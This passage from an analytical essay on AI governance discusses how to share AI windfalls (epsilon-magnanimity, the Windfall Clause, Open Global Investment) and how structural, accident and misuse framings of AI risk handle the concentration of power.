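That is 5 per cent of about $6.1 quadrillion, so the world economy would have to grow to roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, depending on whether one adjusts for price differences between countries. Six doublings would multiply it by 64. Over the past century, output per person has doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take 210 years. Hanson thinks that after human-level AI the economy could double every year or even every month, so six doublings would take six years or six months.

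The calculation leaves out the cost of the healthcare and entertainment. It also keeps the population at 7.6 billion, although Bostrom and colleagues expected that people could copy digital minds very quickly. If minds with a claim to an income multiplied as fast as the economy grew, the cost would never become a small share of output. Five per cent is also not a minute fraction. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that it is half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans give to charity, but the economy would have to grow another fiftyfold before 0.1 per cent of output could pay for the same income.

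They then argued that great wealth changes which differences in generosity matter. If a poor state gives 0.1 per cent of its income in foreign aid, the effect is almost the same as giving nothing. But a state might become so rich that 0.1 per cent would give everyone on Earth an excellent life. It would then matter enormously whether the state gave 0.1 per cent or nothing, but giving 10 per cent instead of 0.1 would make little further difference.

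Suppose one ruler is equally likely to give away 10 per cent of world output or nothing, while another always gives 0.1 per cent. The first gives 50 times as much on average. If ending poverty costs 10 per cent of output, the first ruler has an even chance of ending it, while the second covers only a hundredth of the cost. If growth brings the cost down to 0.1 per cent, the first still has only an even chance, but the second is certain to succeed. In a cornucopia, then, avoiding zero altruism matters more than raising the average.

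The same reasoning applies to causes that powerful people care about only slightly. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a planner who cares mostly about meat-eaters and a tiny bit about animals. While the country is poor, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. Once the country is rich enough that the extra cost of meat no longer matters, she discourages factory farming. A planner who did not care about animals at all would never do so.

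They gave three grounds for the principle. First, many people today would prefer such a future, especially those who want something they cannot afford now but that would be cheap for a rich world. Second, the principle protects against moral mistakes. People unsure which moral theory is right can imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely they think it is to be right. A theory with few seats could still win something that takes almost nothing from the others. Third, powerful people may want to be charitable, feel that they ought to be, or at least not want to be "a complete jerk".

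The last two grounds can persuade a dominant actor only if the actor already has some doubt or kindness. The first gives everyone else a reason to want the actor's generosity, but no way to get it.

### One giver or many?

In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues described two ways to achieve an epsilon-magnanimous future. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or at least one extremely powerful actor could be minimally generous.

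These are not equally safe. Let each actor have a 10 per cent chance of caring about some cause, independently of the others. If one actor controls everything, the chance that nobody helps is 90 per cent. If 50 actors share control equally, it is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about half of 1 per cent. Each of them has 2 per cent of the world's resources, so any one of them could pay for a cause that costs 0.1 per cent by giving up a twentieth of what they have. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid zero altruism therefore has a strong reason to prefer many powers to one. The advantage is smaller if the actors think alike, and a world with more actors may also contain more who want to do harm, which was Bostrom's worry about vulnerable worlds.

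### Living on a ruler's kindness

A ruler could satisfy the principle while keeping every political decision for himself. Even an economy that gives everyone plenty can't give everyone plenty of influence over a shared decision, because one person's larger share leaves less for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues can reply that they never meant the principle to stand alone, since they also wanted to limit the concentration of power and let people control their own lives. A ruler could grant some of that control, such as letting people choose their religion, their spouse and where they live, while giving up almost no resources. But if people have no say in government, they can't stop him from taking these freedoms back.

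The principle also covers only values that meet "little objection" apart from their cost. A newspaper costs far less than an income for everyone on Earth, but a dictator who closes one does so because he objects to what it prints. Free elections and independent courts are also cheap and would meet the same kind of objection, so a dictator could comply with the principle without allowing any of them.

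The restriction makes sense because some wishes conflict. Some people would like their neighbours' religion suppressed, which might also take few resources, but nobody can satisfy both that wish and the neighbours' wish to worship. Technology may end some conflicts of values, as Bostrom and colleagues hoped artificial meat would end the one between meat-eaters and animals. One could also weigh objections by how many people hold them. If a dictator were the only person who objected to a free press, the principle would then require a free press, but the dictator would be the person who had to carry out the principle.

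A ruler who gives generously can later stop. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that he or a successor ends the payments for good, the chance that they last a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Few rulers would bother to end everyone's payments when they cost so little, but a ruler might cut off his critics as a punishment. That threat works better the less the money matters to him and the more it matters to them.

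A ruler might avoid this danger by making his generosity binding. Bostrom and colleagues thought that more reliable ways of making commitments might become available, and the ruler could perhaps program machines to keep paying everyone regardless of his later orders. But the same technology could also entrench his rule.

Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, would object even if the payments never stopped. For them, freedom means that nobody has the power to interfere in your life at will. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind, and the slave may work hard to keep him in a good mood. People who depended on an all-powerful ruler's generosity for $40,000 a year would be in much the same position.

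One can answer that a family without clean water may reasonably care more about the water than about who controls the pipe. The paper is also meant to appeal to people with many political views, and not all of them define freedom as Pettit does. But it calls for a "guaranteed floor", and a guarantee needs someone who can enforce it. A completely dominant ruler can only promise such a floor, because he would not be completely dominant if a court or a rival could make him keep his word.

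### A promise made in advance

It might be easier to get a binding promise before anyone becomes dominant. This is the idea behind the Windfall Clause, in which an AI company commits to giving away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. According to the EA Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*, Bostrom first proposed it. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause* (2020).

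"The Windfall Clause" defines a windfall as annual profit before income tax of at least about 1 per cent of world output. It uses a share instead of a fixed sum because a profit that is enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. Its illustrative payment schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit.

| Band of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that band the company gives away |
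|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In 2018, Apple's profits were about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. The only company O'Keefe and colleagues placed above the first band was Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and they found no company in history that would have reached the third. The 1 per cent band is there partly for practice, because a company that has already paid small amounts for years will find it harder to claim that it never meant to be bound.

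One of their examples is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It would give

- nothing from its first $268 billion;
- 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
- 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10 per cent of the profit. It would be by far the largest corporate gift in history, but it comes to about $64 a year for each of 7.6 billion people. Even in an economy of $6 quadrillion, a single company would have to earn about 16 per cent of world output before this schedule produced enough to give everyone $40,000. The company in the example keeps about $4.5 trillion a year, which would buy a great deal of political influence.

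O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a company would benefit from signing because the promise would win goodwill from customers, help to attract researchers who want to work for a responsible employer, and make governments less likely to seize the company. They cited a precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made so much money from uranium for the first atomic bombs that its profits became a political embarrassment. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits, and the Congolese had no vote on either the offer or the refusal.

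The promise is also cheap while a windfall seems unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. They discounted future costs at 10 per cent a year, because investors value money due decades from now much less. On these assumptions, the expected cost of the promise in 2019 was $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Signing would cost far more for a company that expected a windfall, so O'Keefe and colleagues thought supporters of the clause should hurry.

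### Would a court enforce it?

Company directors have a duty to act in the company's interests, and giving away hundreds of billions of dollars seems to breach that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Its courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, but they require donations to be reasonable. They use as a guide a tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of taxable income. Under the schedule above, a company would give away more than 10 per cent of its profits once those profits exceeded about 1.9 per cent of world output.

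O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compared the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. Those options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for running a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

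O'Keefe and colleagues also thought the promise would bind the company. American courts have traditionally favoured pledges to charity and often enforce them even if the charity has promised nothing in return. If a shareholder later asked a court to stop the payments, the court would probably refuse to take away the rights of innocent recipients. Chinese company law seemed encouraging because it requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", although they stressed that none of them was an expert on it.

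English law looks less favourable. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warned that damages would probably not make up for a broken promise, and that in many situations a court would not order the company to keep it, which might make the clause practically unenforceable. Even if a remedy were possible, uncertainty about it could tempt a company to default. If the company owes $488 billion and sees an even chance that a court will make it pay in full, refusing to pay costs it $244 billion on average, plus legal fees.

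The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that any legal drafting would be good enough. In a 2020 critique, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he observed that lawyers must write the clause on a small budget today, but a company with a windfall could spend trillions looking for a loophole. If the drafters had $10 million and the company later spent $10 trillion, it would have spent a million times as much as they had.

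He looked for lawsuits with a comparable imbalance. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two campaigners who had very little money. They spent about £30,000 over ten years, not counting their own time and some free legal advice, while the company reportedly spent several million dollars. McDonald's outspent them by less than a thousand to one, yet the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair to them.

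Leike imagined a company with a profit of $11 trillion and thought it would be rational to spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause. He said he had made up these figures, and they are too high for the schedule above. With world output at its 2017 level, the company would owe about $2.9 trillion, so spending more than that to escape would make no sense. A commenter added that extra lawyers eventually stop helping, because the result depends on the judge and the evidence. But a company with trillions at stake could also try to change the judge or the law.

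O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that a company that owed large sums would be one of the most powerful actors in the world, and that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggested giving the recipients part-ownership of the company and access to any AI that gave the company an advantage in court. These measures could help against a rich company in a state whose courts still work, but not against an actor with a decisive strategic advantage, who could ignore the courts.

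### Who would spend the money?

The EA Forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause could concentrate power further. Profits normally belong to shareholders, including many people who own a little of each large company through a pension or an index fund. If a company has to spend half of its highest profits "for the benefit of humanity", its chief executive may get to decide what that means. He could not spend the money on personal luxuries such as a yacht, but he could probably use it to support his favourite political causes.

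O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that shared profits would make a race to build AI less dangerous. If two companies compete for a prize of 100 without a profit-sharing clause, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If a clause makes the winner give 40 to causes that both companies value, the winner keeps 60 and losing is less bad, so both have less reason to cut corners on safety. But if the winner's chief executive spends the 40 on causes that the loser hates, losing is worse than it would be without a clause.

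This criticism doesn't apply to everything in the original proposal. A commenter pointed out that O'Keefe and colleagues had sketched trusts that the company would not control, and had suggested that the public might elect some of the people who distribute the money. The post's writer replied that the criticism was about how companies would probably apply the idea in practice. The writer's remedy is for companies to name the recipients before anyone knows which company will win, and ideally for all of them to name the same ones.

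Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled the race mathematically in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and found that companies would gain from joining a clause in many situations, provided they believed the others would keep their promises. But if a company could evade its promise by outspending the recipients in court, as Leike feared, its rivals would have little reason to believe it.

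No AI company appears to have adopted a Windfall Clause. The post on chief executives reports no known case of a company signing anything similar and also setting up a legally binding trust to receive the money. OpenAI set the nearest precedent by limiting its first investors' returns to a hundred times what they had put in (at most $1 billion on a $10 million investment) and promising any excess to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limits when it reorganised in 2025.

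### Income, shares and votes

A company that paid everything it owed under the clause would still decide what to do with its AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely avoided the question of who should control the technology. They thought a company might pay in shares instead of cash, but these shares would carry no votes, to avoid legal problems.

O'Keefe and colleagues also discussed an earlier proposal that did deal with control, a "Sovereign Automation Fund". It would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to a large group of people, possibly everyone in the world. Each person would also have a vote, which they could not sell or give away, on how the fund used its shares. O'Keefe and colleagues doubted this would work. The shares would be extremely expensive, and directors often have ways to block a buyer who acquires as little as 10 or 15 per cent of a company.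 At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the share structure made it impossible to buy a meaningful say.

Some later proposals have focused on income. The Future of Life Institute supports a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone born on Earth would own a share. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its own economic proposals. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that the company also announced an initial $200 million for research on how AI affects jobs and the economy.

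Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises Anthropic's plan, which has three levels. Governments would start now with capital accounts and insurance against lower wages. If unemployment reached recession levels, they would expand unemployment benefits. They would introduce something like a basic income, and new taxes to pay for it, only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. So the largest payments would depend on how many people had lost their jobs, whereas under the Windfall Clause they depend on how much one company earns. The plan could therefore help people even if many companies shared the profits and none had a windfall. But none of the three levels would give the public a say in how companies use AI.

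All of this depends on governments, but Windfall Trust observed in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* that most were only beginning to deal with AI's economic effects and that few policymakers were developing specific responses.

Bostrom (2025) returned to the subject in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposing that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence while people all over the world buy their shares. Governments would set rules for responsible development, and stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation would reassure investors. Countries could add international agreements where desirable and feasible. Foreign governments could also invest, according to the LessWrong summary *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*. Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo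 resembles, and said he did not hold it with great conviction.

He thought it would be robust because it relies on property rights, which people have long tested, whereas nobody has tried a newly designed world institution. Unlike a Windfall Clause, it would also give investors in many countries a legal claim on the company before there is any windfall. But people can buy shares only if they have money. The girl in Azerbaijan whom Bostrom and colleagues wanted to compensate for the risk would own nothing unless somebody bought shares for her. Her government could do so, but it would then presumably cast the votes.

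Shares do not always bring much control either. Zuckerberg owns 13 per cent of Meta but controls 61 per cent of its votes, according to a headline that Fortune ran beside Kahn's *The times they are a-changin’* (2026). Each of his shares therefore counts for about ten of the other owners' shares. Millions of people could buy into such a company and still be unable to outvote its founder. Bostrom's stronger corporate governance would have to limit such unequal voting rights if wide ownership is to spread power as well as income.

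Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends an international project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence, designed to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The model is Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly owned and ran communications satellites from the 1960s. A monopoly would concentrate a great deal of power, as would the international agency with sole control of AI that Dafoe discussed in his agenda. But if no member could direct the project alone, a would-be dictator in the leading country would also have to win over or defeat the other members.

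## Is concentrated power an accident, a misuse or a structural risk?

A Windfall Clause binds a company, and a joint project binds its member countries. Both depend on identifying in advance who might gain too much power. But power can also become concentrated because a whole industry or a group of rival states responds to the same pressures, even if no company or state wants that result. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed a way of looking at such harms in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Lawfare, a law and national security website, published the short article in February 2019, less than six months after Dafoe's agenda.

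### The last step before the harm

At the time, most analysts divided the risks from AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that someone uses AI unethically, usually out of malice. A fraudster might trick people with a fake video, or a terrorist turn a drone into a bomb that finds its own target. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Governments can try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous technology away from people likely to abuse it and punishing those who do, and engineers can try to prevent accidents by building systems that are easier to understand and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

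Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the accident and misuse views focus only on the last step in a chain of causes, where one person could have prevented the harm by behaving better. They gave the First World War as an example. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, Europe's railways helped to cause the war even though they worked as designed and nobody had to misuse them. Because the timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, so governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves could not wait to see what their neighbours intended.

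Zwetsloot and Dafoe called their alternative the structural perspective. Social scientists use "structure" for the circumstances and incentives in which people act, and "agency" for what particular people choose to do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would not change the risk much. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

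Suppose that 20 skiers cross an unstable slope, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

Keeping one skier at home lowers the overall risk only to 86 per cent, while a gentler slope that halves the risk from each skier lowers it to 64 per cent.

### From AI to structure, and back

AI can increase structural risk. Nuclear deterrence requires each side to be able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track its rival's submarines and missiles, the rival might fear losing them and fire first in a crisis, perhaps starting a war that involved no AI weapons. Similarly, if AI helps hackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added economic examples in a single sentence: AI could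 create monopolies by favouring big companies, replace workers with machines, and erode privacy by making data easier to collect and sell.

Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look worse than its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

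A country can change such pressures through laws and regulators, if the regulators have enough money and expertise, but nobody has the authority to do so between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted more social scientists and historians to work on AI policy, and governments to develop shared rules that would change many actors' behaviour at once. They knew this would be hard, for much the same reasons Dafoe had given in his agenda, but governments had managed something similar before, for instance with the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

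Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not mention authoritarian rule or the concentration of power. They came closest in the sentence about monopolies and privacy, and in a remark that technology can make a competition seem winner-take-all. Dafoe had recently put robust totalitarianism first in his own list of extreme risks, so he is unlikely to have forgotten it. The article argued that a category of risk was missing, and the examples of a nuclear crisis and a car crash were enough to show this. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves where tyranny belongs in the scheme.

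### Where Dafoe put tyranny in 2020

Dafoe partly answered this question the following year in an essay on AI governance, which described several ways of imagining advanced AI. People who take the "superintelligence perspective" picture one or a few superintelligent machines. Others picture an "ecology" of many different AI systems, some of them more like services or companies than agents. Most economists see AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, that could transform society even if no machine ever became superintelligent.

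He thought structural risks are easiest to see from the ecology perspective and, especially, the general-purpose perspective. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person or group for these.

Among the dangers that these broader perspectives make clearer, he also included a world that was "much more unequal, undemocratic, and inhospitable to human labor". It could result from winner-take-all markets, the replacement of workers, and authoritarian surveillance and control. At the extreme, AI could bring about "(global) robust totalitarianism". The word "global" extends the risk beyond a single country, which had been the scope of the agenda's discussion of forms of government.

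Dafoe gave two reasons why people who worry about existential risk should care about these processes. They could permanently lock in bad values, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. They could also make governments less competent and so worse at dealing with other existential risks.

But it is odd to call "authoritarian surveillance and control" a process, since somebody has to do the controlling. The structural view explains why a ruler is tempted to watch his opponents, but leaves out his decision to act on what he learns.

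The essay also discusses concentrated power under superintelligence. Dafoe wrote that the developer of a superintelligence would have to decide how to organise control over it and share its benefits, which he called "constitution design". The work needed to address concentrated power therefore depends on how one expects AI to develop. Someone who expects a single laboratory to build superintelligence suddenly should try to influence that laboratory, while someone who expects AI to spread like electricity should worry about competition law, police powers and relations between states. Dafoe was unsure which to expect and wanted people to work on both.

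### Four ways to concentrate power

The table applies the scheme to four cases that Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not discuss.

| Case | Closest fit | Would stopping one person prevent it? | Who could act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general stages a coup with AI weapons that obey him | Misuse | Yes, if nobody else has the same access and ambition | Whoever controls access to the weapons |
| An elected leader gradually takes over the courts, police and press | Misuse with structural causes | Probably, if it happens early enough | Courts, legislators and officials |
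| A company wins most of the market with a better product | Structure | No, because a rival would probably win instead | Competition regulators |
| A state adopts mass surveillance because its rival has done so | Structure | No, because the next leader would face the same pressure | Both governments, through a treaty |

Arresting the general behind the coup may not solve much, because if ten officers can each give the weapons orders, any of them could do the same. The army may also have bought the weapons only because a neighbouring country did. A government that thinks in terms of misuse will vet its officers and punish plotters. One that also considers structure might limit how much of its army any one person can command, which would help even if the vetting failed.

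The elected leader is harder to classify because his case changes over time. In his first year, he might, with parliament's approval, buy cameras to fight crime and replace retiring officials with software. Nobody is misusing anything yet, and he may not even have a plan. Five years later, he uses the cameras to blackmail judges. This is plainly misuse, but many people made it possible through decisions that seemed reasonable. By this point it may be impossible to stop him, though it would have been easy in the first year, when nobody saw a need to.

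The structural explanation works well for the company. Suppose an AI system costs $10 billion to develop and almost nothing to copy. A company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a company with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less, win over its rival's customers and then charge less still. Replacing its founder would not change this arithmetic. But the arithmetic only explains why one company wins, not whether its owner then pays his taxes and obeys the regulators or buys newspapers and bribes politicians.

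The last case is a form of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two states assigns a score of 4 to being the only one with mass surveillance, 3 to neither having it, 2 to both having it, and 1 to being the only one without it. Whatever its rival does, a state gains 1 by adopting surveillance. Both therefore adopt it and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither had it. A president who cared about privacy and gave up surveillance alone would reduce his country's score to 1.

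One reader of Dafoe's essay doubted that competition had done much to erode privacy. The reader thought the main causes were governments, which do not face strong competitive pressure directly, and consumers who gave up privacy for cheaper or better services. In reply, Dafoe described competitive pressure in general as the slope of a curve that shows how a competitor's chance of winning rises with effort. This fits his earlier suggestion that close races are the most dangerous.

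The reader's doubt is serious in the case of surveillance. The scores above are for states, but surveillance takes privacy from citizens, and their ruler may be glad to watch them. If he kept the cameras after relations with the rival improved, that would suggest the rivalry was partly an excuse. A government could still wish to control its own people after a treaty removed its fear of a rival. If enforcing the treaty required a powerful world authority, that would create the danger Bostrom and Dafoe discussed in their work on stabilisation.

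### A category or a way of looking?

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) would object to the column headed "Closest fit". In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, they argued that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than a separate category of risk. On their view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the danger from AI is structural, but one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular danger and whether changing people's incentives would reduce it more than other measures would.

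They still found it useful to distinguish two overlapping groups: AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, and "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause, such as a nuclear war that starts because AI has exposed hidden missiles. They put surveillance and monopoly in the second group and noted that neither requires malice or incompetence. They described the harm from surveillance as a loss of privacy, which is accurate but leaves out what a ruler can do with the information.

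Clarke later lost some of his enthusiasm for sorting risks in this way. Replying to a comment on the post, he wrote that it mostly adds confusing abstraction, and that it matters more to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture. This is good advice for the case of the elected leader. The leader may be malicious, the legislators may not understand the software they are voting for, and the leader's party has an incentive to keep a winner.

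David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, objected much more angrily to the existing vocabulary. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argued that both words give a false picture of how AI might destroy humanity. "Accident" makes the disaster sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain who destroys the world on purpose, which almost nobody wants to do. He thought it more likely that somewhat selfish people would accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He considered most existential risk from AI structural in this sense, like climate change.

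This argument works better for extinction than for tyranny. Almost nobody wants to kill everyone, but plenty of people have wanted absolute power, and some have got it. One commenter, Evan Murphy, pointed out that "misuse" still describes cases in which AI obeys operators with bad aims. Krueger partly agreed, but he wanted to separate such "unsavory things" from human extinction and concentrate on extinction, because he thought the rest easily becomes political and makes cooperation harder. That may be a sound tactic for preventing extinction, but it leaves concentrated power for others to address, even though a permanent world tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

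Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, thought the risk of global totalitarianism was small but not negligible if people solve the alignment problem. He distinguished disasters that developers intend from those they do not. If someone tries to become dictator but fails to align the AI, he would call the result an accident, because the person's aims no longer affect what happens. So whether the general's coup is an accident or a misuse depends on how well his AI obeys him. A government that counted only accidents would therefore record an improvement if better alignment let the coup succeed.

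Calling a risk "structural" can also serve as an excuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed that people describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though nobody did anything wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but replied that calling something an accident suggests developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Both worries apply to concentrated power. A monopolist can say that competition forced him to grow, and a president can blame a foreign rival for his decision to install surveillance cameras.

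A reader of Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested using the finer distinctions that lawyers make. In the case of the elected leader, they might work like this:

- Intent: the leader buys the surveillance system in order to blackmail judges.
- Oblique intent: the company that sells it knows what he will do, but only wants the money.
- Recklessness: a minister knows that he might do it and signs the contract anyway.
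- Negligence: a legislator should have seen the danger and never asked.
- Accident: an engineer who wrote part of the software for traffic cameras could not have expected any of this.

These distinctions show that several people had a chance to stop the leader and could owe different duties to the public. The distinctions would be harder to apply to the company that wins its market honestly, since everyone involved may have behaved well.

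### Responsibility and feedback

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, built a whole classification around accountability. They asked whose actions lead to a harm to society, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately. This gave them six types of risk:

1. Nobody in particular is responsible.
2. The effects are bigger than the developers expected.
3. The effects are worse than the developers expected.
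4. The developers do not care about the harm.
5. Criminals use AI as a weapon.
6. States use AI as a weapon.

They cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the first type, which also covers any risk that the other five miss, so the list is complete. But they admitted that a complete classification can be useless, as it would be if it sorted risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

None of the six types is specifically about concentrated power. Critch and Russell discussed state weapons mainly as a danger in war, although they also mentioned that mass killing could leave whole populations living in fear and oppression. A general who stages a coup doesn't fit neatly under either criminals or the state, since he serves the state until the coup. To reduce conflict over powerful AI systems, Critch and Russell wanted researchers to develop formal ways for several parties to share control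 of them. Like the divided keys that Bostrom suggested for surveillance, this could also stop a general from using an army's weapons on his own authority.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, made power more central, naming trust, power and incentives as the main drivers of structural risk. He also adapted Clarke's division, separating dangers that begin with social structures from those that begin with AI systems, and added a category for feedback loops that steadily worsen a problem.

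In one of these loops, rivalry between states leads governments to invest more in AI and to feel that they can't wait. They come to depend on the products of a few leading companies, which makes those companies more powerful. Kilian called this a subtle form of state capture. The table above lists the company and the rival states in separate rows, but in his account each makes the other harder to deal with. For example, a defence ministry that relied on the winning company might resist a regulator's attempt to break it up.

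Kilian's discussion of open-source AI also shows how a remedy for misuse can concentrate power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that restricting access to AI models takes power from individuals and gives it to a select few. Kilian considered this concern valid but feared that full release would give hostile states and criminals the latest models. He suggested intermediate degrees of openness.

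Kilian proposed studying these loops with scenarios and simulations, so his framework is a set of hypotheses that still need testing. It is also very broad, because he thought that most risks from AI have structural causes. He called the question of which cause comes first "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". If most risks are structural, calling a risk structural doesn't help a government decide what to do first.

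### Where later lists put it

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal article about the European Union's AI law, cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structural risk and treats accidents, misuse and structure as risks that organisations must manage when they develop or deploy AI. This makes each company responsible for structural risk, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe had argued that one actor often cannot reduce it alone. If a company refused to sell surveillance software to a dictator, for example, a less scrupulous competitor could sell it instead.

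*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, puts concentrated power under malicious use. It distinguishes "bottom-up" misuse by citizens, such as terrorism, from "top-down" misuse by governments and companies. But its main scenario starts with governments' fear of terrorists with AI, not with malice. They increase surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority, but go too far, and a totalitarian regime takes root. In the terms of the 2019 article, the danger of terrorism has changed the incentives of people who were trying to prevent it.

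This placement also affects the proposed remedies. The chapter recommends better biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous AI, software that detects misuse, and legal liability for developers. These mostly protect the public from terrorists or careless companies, and restricting access could concentrate power further. Hendrycks and his colleagues recognised the need for a balance. Ideally, they wrote, a democratically accountable body would control any extremely dangerous systems, under strong checks, and would monitor people no more than necessary. They did not explain who would stop a government that had escaped those checks.

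A narrower definition of misuse can leave out the most powerful culprits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts risks into four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines misuse as a user telling an AI to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". If the head of an AI company used the company's system to seize power, his act could fall outside all four categories. It is not misuse if he decides what the developer intends. It is not misalignment if the AI obeys him, and he has made no mistake. It is also not structural, because the paper limits that category to harms that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented.

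The definition makes sense for a company that wants to protect its products from outsiders, and the paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. But under this definition, the company's own categories may not cover the people best placed to misuse a powerful system. Someone outside the company, such as a court, a regulator or an independent auditor, would have to watch them.

Other writers disagree about whether the danger arrives suddenly or gradually. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes "catastrophic aligned AGI misuse", in which a group or individual gains control of artificial general intelligence and uses it to dominate the world. It treats this separately from the accumulative risk that competition leads people to hand control to machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), by contrast, lists power concentration among the accumulative systemic risks, beside mass unemployment and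 value lock-in. A sudden seizure calls for safeguards on who can command the most capable systems, and the first paper uses it as a reason not to race to build them. If power accumulates slowly, legislators and competition regulators have more time, but no obvious point at which they must act.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) based on a review of existing classifications, uses one taxonomy for how a risk comes about and another for the kind of harm. Accident, misuse and structure describe how a risk comes about, while concentrated power is a kind of harm, so someone can record a coup and a monopoly as different routes to the same harm. The taxonomy of harms puts the centralisation of power under socioeconomic and environmental harms. This makes it look like a matter for economic ministries and competition regulators, which might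 not see a military coup carried out with robot soldiers as their responsibility.

Separate headings can also make related risks look independent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used the repository's descriptions, 272 experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, with an uncertainty range of 12.0 to 21.6 per cent. "Competitive dynamics" here means a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems. If such a race also helped one company to dominate the world, the same catastrophe could count under both competition and centralised power. Adding the percentages would then exaggerate the total, and a government working on only one heading might overlook a cause listed under the other.

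The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose classification of risks has the most official backing, has no section devoted to concentrated power. It divides the risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had divided them into misuse, accidents and structure. Its eight sections on particular risks cover criminal uses, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. In a foreword, however, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw names concentration of power among the wider impacts that the report reviews.

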